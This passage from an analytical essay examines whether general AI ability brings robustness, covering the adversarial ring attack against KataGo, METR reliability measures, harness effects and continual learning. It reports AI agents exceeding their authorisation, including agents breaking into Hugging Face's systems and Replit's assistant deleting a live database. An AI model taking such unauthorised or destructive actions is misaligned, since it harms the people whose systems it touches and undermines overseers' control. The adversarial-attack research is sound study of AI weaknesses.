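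The theorem implies that an agent needs a larger causal model to be robust in a larger environment. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward where patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI with the same ability would need similar knowledge. An AI that was robust in wards, kitchens, offices and streets would need a causal model of all of them.

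A collection of separate models might not be enough for this. A storm can cut the power to a hospital's pumps and also keep its staff at home. If one program models the pumps and another models the staff, neither represents the storm as the cause of both problems. The theorem requires the model to include every variable that influences the payoff and the causal links among those variables, so separate programs would have to share this information. At that scale, the knowledge required starts to resemble what an adult knows.

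Even this knowledge would not amount to general intelligence, which on most definitions includes learning new skills. The theorem also sets a standard that people don't meet. No adult makes nearly optimal decisions after every possible change in their surroundings, and adults often do badly before they learn.

### Robustness without a complete model

Engineers can also make systems robust without understanding everything that might go wrong. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) argues that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world. Nobody can list every consequence of an action, or every condition for a car engine to start, which would include that "there is no potato in the tail pipe". A complete model would also be so complex that learning it would take an enormous amount of data.

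Dietterich distinguishes known unknowns, which are in a system's model but have uncertain values, from unknown unknowns, which the model leaves out. For the pump agent, the state of the filter is a known unknown and the flood is an unknown unknown. University of Edinburgh's *Thomas G. Dietterich* (2018), a talk announcement, lists probabilistic inference and robust optimisation as methods for known unknowns. Robust optimisation looks for a plan that works across a range of possible values. If a bridge can probably hold 10 tonnes but the estimate may be off by one tonne, the robust plan is to send a 9-tonne lorry. Ordinary optimisation would choose a 10-tonne lorry, and Dietterich warns that the best solution often lies at such a limit, where the model is most likely to be wrong.

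Dietterich looks to biology for ways to handle unknown unknowns. Organisms survive in complex and dangerous environments with incomplete and perhaps inaccurate models of them. They have spare parts, such as a second copy of most genes and several chemical pathways for making the same critical molecule. Populations are diverse and spread out, so a single drought or disease is less likely to kill them all. Dietterich says that evolution can be seen as optimising robustness and does not necessarily increase intelligence. Bacteria, for example, are robust without much intelligence.

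Redundancy works in machines too. The pump agent could run the standby pump every day and never lose more than 1 unit compared with the best decision, whatever happened to the filter and the motor. It wouldn't need to know how the faults were related. This does not contradict Richens and Everitt, because their result is only informative when regret is small. A factory can therefore rely on a second pump if it can accept losing an extra unit a day, but it needs an agent that knows how the faults are related if its decisions must be nearly optimal.

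Backup components help only if they don't all fail together. Suppose a car has three pedestrian detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians, independently, and it brakes if at least two of them detect someone. The car then misses about 0.03% of pedestrians. But if all three detectors learned from the same photographs, taken in sunny weather, they may all fail in fog, and having three would help very little.

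Engineers can also restrict where a system operates, although this works only as long as people can enforce the restriction. A shuttle that drives slowly along one fixed route meets fewer changes than a taxi, and a factory robot in a cage with constant lighting meets fewer still. By the logic of the theorem, a restricted system needs less causal knowledge because it has to make good decisions under fewer interventions.

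When something unexpected happens, a system may be able to detect trouble and stop. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) describes Dietterich's project to make AI more robust through anomaly detection, which looks for unusual situations. A detector does not have to identify the cause. For example, a car can report that its engine has failed to start without having a concept of a potato. The system can also hand control to a person, as the 2025 draft standard allows.

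Stopping can prevent a system from doing its job. In *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich defines a robust system as one that "remains safe and successful" despite errors, sensor failures, cyberattacks and changes in the world. A car that parks whenever it rains may be safe, but it doesn't get its passengers home. An aircraft cannot stop in midair. A detector can also miss an unfamiliar situation that looks familiar.

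Robustness to many kinds of change therefore does not require general intelligence if the environment is limited, or if people accept a system that wastes resources and often stops. Marcus's robust AI can't rely on these methods as much, because it has to keep solving problems across the range that an ordinary adult faces. It would need broad causal knowledge and the ability to learn about things its original model left out. These are large parts of human-level general intelligence, though the theorem does not prove that a system with both would have the rest.

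### Can a tiny shift destroy general intelligence?

In the preprint *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) questions whether general intelligence itself can be robust. Under Majumdar's definition, a system counts as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution of how often each task occurs, a way of scoring performance and a resource budget. It must meet nine conditions, including breadth, transfer and robustness. Breadth requires a set score on a set share of the tasks, such as 95% of them.

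This part of the argument is convincing. A system that does well on one mix of tasks may do badly on another, so a claim of generality should specify the mix, just as a claim of robustness should specify its domain. But Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" shifts in the distribution can make a system lose its status as AGI, which makes general intelligence sound extremely fragile.

Majumdar measures a shift by its total variation distance, which is the largest difference in how often any possible group of tasks occurs under the old and new distributions. If 2 in every 100 tasks are replaced by others, the distance is at most 0.02.

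A small shift of this kind can't do much to an average score. Let $s$ be the system's score on a task, from 0 to 1, and let $\mu$ and $\mu'$ be the old and new distributions. The average score equals the share of tasks that score at least $t$, averaged over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[s] = \int_0^1 \mu(s \ge t)\,dt$$

For every $t$, the tasks that score at least $t$ form a group, so their share changes by no more than the total variation distance $d_{TV}$. The average of those shares can't change by more than that either:

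$$|\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu'}[s]| \le d_{TV}(\mu, \mu')$$

If a system's average score is 0.95 and the task distribution shifts by 0.02, its new average is at least 0.93. It falls to 0.93 only if tasks on which the system scores zero replace tasks on which it scores perfectly. Majumdar's construction makes every old task slightly rarer and adds a task that the system fails, so the new average is at least 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931.

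A small change in performance can still flip a pass/fail label. If AGI required an average of 0.94, the system would qualify at 0.95 but not at 0.93. The same can happen with the breadth condition. Say a system is allowed to fail up to 5% of tasks and currently fails 4%. A shift of 0.02 towards a task that it fails raises its failure rate to 0.98 × 4% + 2% = 5.92%, so it no longer counts as AGI. Any definition or test with a sharp threshold has this problem, including a driving test.

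Majumdar's proof also doesn't support the phrase "arbitrarily small". It requires a shift larger than the failure rate that the definition allows, so if the definition allows 5%, the shift must exceed 0.05. A smaller shift is enough only if the system's failure rate is already close to that limit, and an arbitrarily small one only if it is exactly at the limit.

A related theorem, on the impossibility of universal robustness, has a more serious flaw. Majumdar's robustness condition allows performance to drop noticeably on a certain share of tasks. But the theorem says that the condition fails if a change causes such a drop on any share above zero. If rewording questions causes a drop on 1% of tasks and the condition allows 5%, the system clearly passes. The proof works only when the allowance is zero. (Majumdar's separate claim that a system can't certify its own generality matters mainly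 for self-improvement.)

The limit on the average applies to any system, so even a digit reader is robust to shifts that are small in total variation. But total variation measures how much of the distribution has changed, and a change that looks minor to a person can affect nearly all of it. When Mu and Gilmer moved every digit, the distance was close to 1, because almost none of the resulting images could have come from the original collection. At that distance the limit allows almost any drop in accuracy, which is why the plain network's accuracy could fall so far. To stay accurate after a shift like that, a system must have learned that moving a digit does not change which digit it is, or its designers must have built that in.

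## Does general ability bring robustness?

More capable systems have usually learned more, so they might become robust without any separate effort. In that case, anyone who built a human-level general intelligence would also have built robust AI in Marcus's sense.

Whether general ability brings robustness depends on the kind of change a system faces. For deliberate attacks, the clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, because nobody doubts the ability of the best Go programs.

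### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Readers of Marcus's 2020 paper had cited AlphaZero as a program that reliably beats people. It learned by self-play, playing a huge number of games against itself. There was good reason to expect such a program to be robust as well as strong. In self-play, any weakness gives the opponent a way to win, so training should remove it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that idealised versions of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

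Wang and colleagues tested this expectation on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns much as AlphaZero does. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it searches possible continuations before it plays. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

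The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to the weights.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training took only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely, so they trained another adversary against the repaired program. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

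| KataGo's search per move | Ring adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two rates come from only 50 games each. More search clearly helps, but a search of 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it, yet it beats a program that beats professionals. Its strategy is simple enough for people to use. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the ring attack by hand against several other top programs.

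People had used KataGo as a practice partner since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. The positions that expose it are rare in ordinary play. If one ordinary game in a million contains a dangerous ring, a program that loses all of those games lowers its win rate by only 0.0001 percentage points, which barely affects its rating or its training. But an attacker who can steer the game towards a ring can make one appear every time. Skill ratings weight each situation by how often it occurs, whereas in Freiesleben and Grote's account of robustness, a single bad case counts in full, however rare it is.

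### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained program, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same program at 4,096 visits.

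Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- More training on known attacks. KataGo's developer had kept adding dangerous positions. A new adversary still won 91% of games against the version from December 2023, at 512 visits. It used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. A new form of the ring attack won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even at 65,536 visits.
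- Repeated rounds of attack and defence. The researchers alternately trained an adversary and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a newly trained one won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, for less than 5% of the defender's computing cost. That adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits.
- A different kind of network. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that doesn't have this restriction. It lost 78% of its games to an adapted ring attack at 65,536 visits.

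A human expert could carry out several of these attacks. People find the various rings much alike and about equally easy to defend against, and they can explain the defence to a novice. The programs learned to handle the particular rings in their training without learning the general idea.

These results disprove the claim that AlphaZero-style training is enough to make a program robust, but they don't show that robustness is impossible. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and in the repeated rounds the researchers used 18 times as much on finding attacks as on defending against them. A faster way of finding varied attacks might therefore produce a much safer program. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

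Go programs are also narrow. A more general system could read a description of the ring attack and perhaps avoid it, which KataGo cannot do. General systems are therefore worth examining separately, although most of the evidence about them concerns ordinary reliability, not deliberate attacks.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures ability in a way that accounts for reliability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of more than a hundred software tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

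A model's 50% and 80% horizons, the lengths of task it can complete at those success rates, can be far apart. In *tdko's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, tdo (2025) quotes METR's results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, about five and a half times shorter.

Users often need more than 80%. METR's curve has roughly this form, where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

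$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

GPT-5's two horizons give $k \approx 0.81$. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because a few broken tasks could distort them and measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

The half-minute figure is only an illustration, since the curve may have the wrong shape. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon is in this flat stretch, where a small change in reliability could move the horizon a long way. Fithian also concludes that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold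 increases.

As models have become more capable, they have become more dependable on tasks of a given length, and their 80% horizon has risen quickly. Blockchain News, a trade site, puts it at 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, more than seven times GPT-5's. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between, which shifted its estimates for older models somewhat (METR, 2026). But the direction is clear, and METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar.

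### How small failure rates add up

There is a simple reason why ability on long tasks and reliability should rise together. If a job has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the job, then the job succeeds with probability $p^n$. For 100 steps:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

Raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of finishing a 100-step job without a mistake from about 37% to about 90%. A system can't do long jobs well unless its steps are very reliable or it can repair its mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

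The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which METR's results contradict. If GPT-5 had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes. METR measured 25 minutes. This suggests that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for the model.

METR's repeated runs show the same thing more directly. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. It therefore lies between the two imaginary agents introduced earlier, one that could fail at any job and one with fixed strengths and weaknesses.

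This pattern limits how many errors can be fixed by trying again. Suppose a user can recognise a correct result and allows five attempts at each task. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 97% of tasks. If only GPT-5's mixed third has that 50% chance, while another third always succeeds and the last third always fails, five attempts produce a success on only about 66% of tasks.

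Errors that share a cause can also make the simple formula too pessimistic. An agent might fail every step in the 1% of jobs that have an unfamiliar file format, and never fail otherwise. Its average failure rate per step is still 1%, but it finishes 99% of its 100-step jobs.

Correcting errors also raises the success rate. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps go wrong for good, and it finishes about 90% of 100-step jobs. An agent can repair a bug in a draft program this way, but it couldn't have restored the live database that Replit's assistant deleted unless someone had kept a backup.

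### Well-defined tasks and real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check. Most real work is messier. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they also do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Moving from tests to real work is therefore a distribution shift, and general ability has not eliminated the resulting drop in performance.

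OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of the company's two-to-four-hour AI research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. Agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models efficiently.

GPT-5 had already reached a 50% success rate on METR's tasks of about two hours in August 2025. The tasks and scoring differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that newer agents do about as well on real work as an older model did on cleaner tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. By his analysis, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Real-world performance is still improving, though, as success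 on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer. Coding and mathematics have gained the most from it, and those gains may not carry over fully to work that needs judgment.

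### Reliability apart from accuracy

The most direct evidence comes from tests that measure reliability separately from accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran every task five times. They also reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail at random and changed the format of data. For each of these changes, they divided the accuracy after the change by the accuracy before it, so a weak model could still score well if its accuracy didn't fall.

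Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over the two years, although accuracy had risen substantially. The gains were moderate on the customer-service tasks and close to zero on the more open-ended assistant tasks. The results varied a great deal between properties:

| Property | Result | Effect of newer or larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Low for all models | Little improvement; small models often do as well or better |
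| Coping with failed tools | Near the maximum for most models | Little room to improve |
| Coping with changed formats | Near the maximum for most models | Little room to improve |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Varies widely between models | Modest improvement |
| Stated confidence that matches average accuracy | Weak in many early models | Clear improvement |
| Higher confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones | Mixed | Better on customer service, no clear gain on assistant tasks |
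| Following set rules, such as checking a customer's identity | Violations now less common | Clear improvement |

Models cope with a broken tool but have trouble with a reworded request, which people would normally find much easier to handle. This is close to what Marcus called pointillistic intelligence, although the pattern is weaker in recent models.

To explain the low consistency scores, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The measure may also contribute, because it counts constant failure as perfect consistency. When a model goes from never succeeding at a task to succeeding three times out of ten, its score falls from 1 to $(2 \times 0.3 - 1)^2 = 0.16$. A model that gains ability can therefore score lower on consistency until it succeeds most of the time. At 99% success, its score is 0.96.

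The objection that sufficient capability makes reliability redundant is partly right, since a system that always succeeds at every task is perfectly consistent. But this applies only to the tasks and wordings on which it always succeeds. A perfect score on one set of questions does not guarantee the same score when somebody rewords them.

Even recent models are not consistently correct. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra on a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. An agent with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would get about this result, because $0.91^5 \approx 0.62$. So would an agent that always answered the same 62.5% of the questions correctly and always missed the rest. We can't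 tell from this figure alone which of the two GPT-6.2 Astra resembles.

OpenAI has also reported improvement in a different kind of dependability. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test around a known failure, and KataGo's retrained versions also did well against the attack they had already faced, so the result may not carry over to new kinds of failure.

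Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, and they used only one harness, the software around the model, for each set of tasks. A different harness might have changed the results considerably, as it did for GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

### One model on two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on the same puzzle environments with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings for how much it reasons:

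| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the high reasoning setting, the harness alone changes Astra's score by 45 points. Across reasoning settings, Astra's scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness but stay within about three points of each other in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

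Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same effect for GPT-5.6 Sol after the company turned on retained reasoning and conversation condensing. News reports later compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best was 62.7%.

The difference in scores shows that Astra's ability depends heavily on its setup, and that a score from one setup is a poor guide to performance in another. It is much weaker evidence about Astra's robustness to small changes in its tasks. The puzzles stay the same, but moving to the Standard harness is more like removing part of the system than rewording a question. A person who lost all memory of their reasoning after every few moves, and had only their own notes to go on, would also do worse.

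### Comparisons with people

People are inconsistent too, and they can be vulnerable to attacks on their perception. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2023 *Nature Communications* paper in which Veerabadran and colleagues found that subtle adversarial changes to images influence both human and machine perception.

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra matches or exceeds ordinary people at handling unfamiliar situations, at least with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. The test environments are new to the player but follow fixed rules and have definite goals. ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

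Amateur Go players beat the adversary that defeats KataGo, so on this task they are more robust than a superhuman program. The comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo, because Wang and colleagues trained the adversary specifically against it. Nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a Go professional, but doing so might well reveal blind spots too. KataGo's blunders still matter, because even a weak human player can see that a ring of stones is in danger.

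### Which changes ability helps with

General ability seems to help most with problems that lower a system's ordinary scores. In everyday work, tools fail and data formats differ. An agent that can't cope with these problems scores lower, so training to raise its score also makes it more robust. Mistakes in long tasks also lower scores, so training reduces them too. Consistency and judgment improve more slowly, perhaps because benchmarks often count only one attempt and because good judgment is harder to reward automatically.

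General ability helps least against attackers, because they look for situations that are too rare to affect an average score. A system can therefore become superhuman and still fail in those situations. More search made KataGo harder to beat, and retraining made attacks take more effort, but neither made it as robust as an amateur against the ring attack.

A general system could therefore match people on average and still not be robust AI in Marcus's sense. It might occasionally fail at things it can usually do, or it might have a blind spot that someone could learn to exploit. A blind spot would do more damage in a machine than in a person, because copies of a program share its weaknesses, and a trick that works on one copy will usually work on all of them.

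## Can a system of fixed ability stay robust?

A system can also become less robust without anyone attacking it, because the world changes. An assistant whose advice matches every current medical guideline at release will give some outdated advice three years later if nobody updates it. Five things can happen to a system after deployment, ranging from no change to recursive self-improvement. How much of this range a system needs to stay robust may depend on its job.

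### A system that never changes

If a system never changes, people can test it once and rely on the results afterwards. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released model keep learning is "loss of certification", not computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, reviews by people who tried to make it misbehave and, increasingly, outside approval. All of these apply to one specific set of weights. When the weights change, somebody has to repeat the tests or hope that the old results still hold.

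In a bounded setting, a system may never need to change. A program that has solved tic-tac-toe will play just as well in a hundred years. A digit reader that sorts printed postcodes under constant lighting will keep working until the typeface or the lighting changes.

Most jobs are less sheltered. Suppose a system's work depends on a large number of facts, such as prices, laws and drug guidelines. If 10% of them change each year and nobody updates the system, the share that still holds after three years is

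$$0.9^3 = 0.729$$

or about 73%. It falls to half after about six and a half years. Tasks that depend on several facts suffer more. If a task needs five of them and they change independently, the chance that all five still hold after three years is $0.729^5$, or about 21%.

The calculation assumes that every fact is equally likely to change. If half of the facts never changed and the other half changed at 20% a year, the system would also lose 10% of its correct facts in the first year, but it would still have about 76% of them after three years and would never fall below 50%. How quickly a fixed system goes out of date therefore depends on the subject. A fixed system that teaches arithmetic might last for decades, while one that gives tax advice could be wrong after the next budget.

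### New facts without new weights

Most AI agents built on language models run with frozen weights, which *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes to the cost and complexity of constant retraining. These agents can still take in new information, most simply through context. If a user pastes a new guideline into the conversation, the model can apply it at once, but only until the conversation ends.

AI developers now rely heavily on very long contexts. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. Long contexts require a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and they don't scale to jobs that depend on weeks of accumulated experience.

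An external memory lasts longer. *Memento-Skills* describes a loop in which an agent retrieves a relevant skill from a stored library, the frozen model carries it out, and the agent revises the library based on the result.

Tablan (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this kind of memory with two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, without changing their weights. In one condition, the agent could only search a fixed set of documents. In the other two, it also wrote down general rules, based either on whether it had succeeded or on corrections. All three conditions started at about the same success rate. Over repeated trials, the rate stayed flat for the agent that could only search, while the agents that wrote rules succeeded more often as their memories filled up.

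This kind of memory also eases the certification problem somewhat, because the rules are in ordinary language and a person can read them and delete bad ones. But the agent has to find the right rule and already be able to follow it, so a rule can help with a specific task without improving the agent's general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that looking things up in a database is no substitute for a memory that builds on experience.

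### New skills through new weights

Test-time training changes the weights for a single task. Suppose a puzzle comes with three solved examples. The system makes variations of them, such as by rotating them or swapping their colours, and trains on these for a few steps. It then solves the puzzle with the adjusted weights and restores the original ones. This can work better than only putting the examples in context, but it requires extra computing for every task, and the system keeps nothing it learned.

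Lasting weight updates keep what the system has learned, but they can erase old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A very small example shows how this happens. A program predicts how many days a parcel will take by adding two weights, one for crossing a border and one for going by air. Each weight is 2, so the program correctly predicts four days for a parcel that goes abroad by air.

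The company starts sending parcels abroad by road, which takes five days, and trains the program only on these. The program's prediction of two days is too low, so training raises the border weight to 5. The air weight stays at 2, because no parcel in the new data goes by air. The program now gets the road parcels right but predicts seven days for air parcels, which still take four.

This forgetting was avoidable. Weights of 5 and −1 would give the right answer for both kinds of parcel, and the program would have found them if the company had mixed some old air parcels into the training data. Large networks also forget because their old and new skills share weights, and training on the new data doesn't penalise damage to the old skills.

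How much a language model forgets also depends on how it learns the new skill. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers from another source, such as a human expert. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in Llama and Qwen models on tasks in instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and did at least as well on the new task.

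*RL's Razor* (2025) looked for the cause by comparing four training methods on science questions:

| Source of the answers | Trains only on good answers | Also trains on bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

Both methods that used the model's own answers preserved earlier knowledge better, so the source of the answers mattered more than whether the model also trained on bad ones. Forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model from its starting point on the new task, as measured by the KL divergence. One form of this measure is

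$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ before training and $q_i$ is its probability afterwards. For example, a model might answer a question wrongly 50% of the time, correctly in a short form 40% of the time and correctly in a long form 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning could remove the wrong answer and leave the other two in proportion, at 80% and 20%. The divergence is then $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the model instead learns to imitate an expert who always uses the long form, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. Both versions of the model are always right, but the second has moved more than three times as far.

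The gap between the two methods may be smaller than these experiments suggest. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than earlier work reported if researchers choose training settings to preserve old skills. Pursuing the largest possible gain on the new task caused severe forgetting, both with ordinary fine-tuning and with a variant that uses the model's own answers. Forgetting therefore seems to be a problem that developers can reduce rather than a fixed barrier to learning after deployment.

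Developers still have to check for it. The 2025 draft standard's rule about retesting on old data would expose the parcel program's mistake immediately. *In-Cell Learning* tries to avoid the certification problem by letting a model learn while its released file stays the same, although one of the eight steps in the argument remains open. Even if the method works, an unchanged file would not be enough to keep the old approvals valid, because the testers approved the model's behaviour, which learning is supposed to change.

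### Intelligence as adaptation

Some researchers think that a system that never learns isn't intelligent. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Pei Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no procedure that is sure to solve the problem, and resources are insufficient when it doesn't have time to run such a procedure. An intelligent system in Wang's sense has limited processing power and must deal with new tasks at any moment, whatever they are about. It adapts by using its past experience to predict the future and by using its limited resources as well as it can.

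For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", so a sorting program has no intelligence, however useful it is. Wang grants that a fixed system is usually simpler and more efficient in a fairly static environment, and that neither a fixed system nor an intelligent one works in a completely unpredictable environment. Learning is useful between these extremes, where things change but the past is still some guide to the future.

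Wang also counts a system as having adapted if it adjusts sensibly to its experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) replied that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. Their point matters even more for robust AI, because users need a system that succeeds. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) ties adaptation more closely to results by defining intelligence as a capacity to build up internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness.

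Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet distinguishes the learning system from the "skill program" it produces, a "frozen version" of what the system can do at one moment. In KataGo's case, the training procedure is the learning system and the finished network is the skill program. The network's superhuman play is therefore not evidence that the network is intelligent.

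Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, criticises Chollet's mathematics. Chollet measures how far a task goes beyond its training examples with a ratio of two program lengths. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that turns the best training solution into a good test solution, and the denominator is the length of the shortest program that solves the test from scratch. These lengths depend on the programming language, so the same task can look very easy in one language and very hard in another. If the lengths are 1 and 100 in one language, the ratio is 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million units longer, they are 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the ratio is almost 1.

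Gurevich also doubts that intelligence consists only of efficiency in acquiring skills, although he accepts that this efficiency is one sign of it. Even by this weaker claim, a system that cannot learn anything new lacks part of general intelligence. It could still be robust in the engineering sense, as the tic-tac-toe program is.

A model with frozen weights can still learn. GPT-6 Astra, for example, used notes to pick up skills on ARC-AGI-3 without retraining. It keeps those skills from one day to the next only if the notes are stored.

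### Is lasting memory a requirement for AGI?

Hendrycks and colleagues make lasting memory a requirement, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for it. It is worth ten of the 100 points, so a system without it can score at most 90%. Four of the ten points are for linking pieces of information, such as a name and a face, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall.

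Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks that a score of up to 90% is still too generous. He describes general intelligence as a set of abilities and the mechanisms that hold them together under stress. If a model scored 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the 70% would have measured something temporary. He proposes teaching a system new material and testing the system on it in later sessions without outside help.

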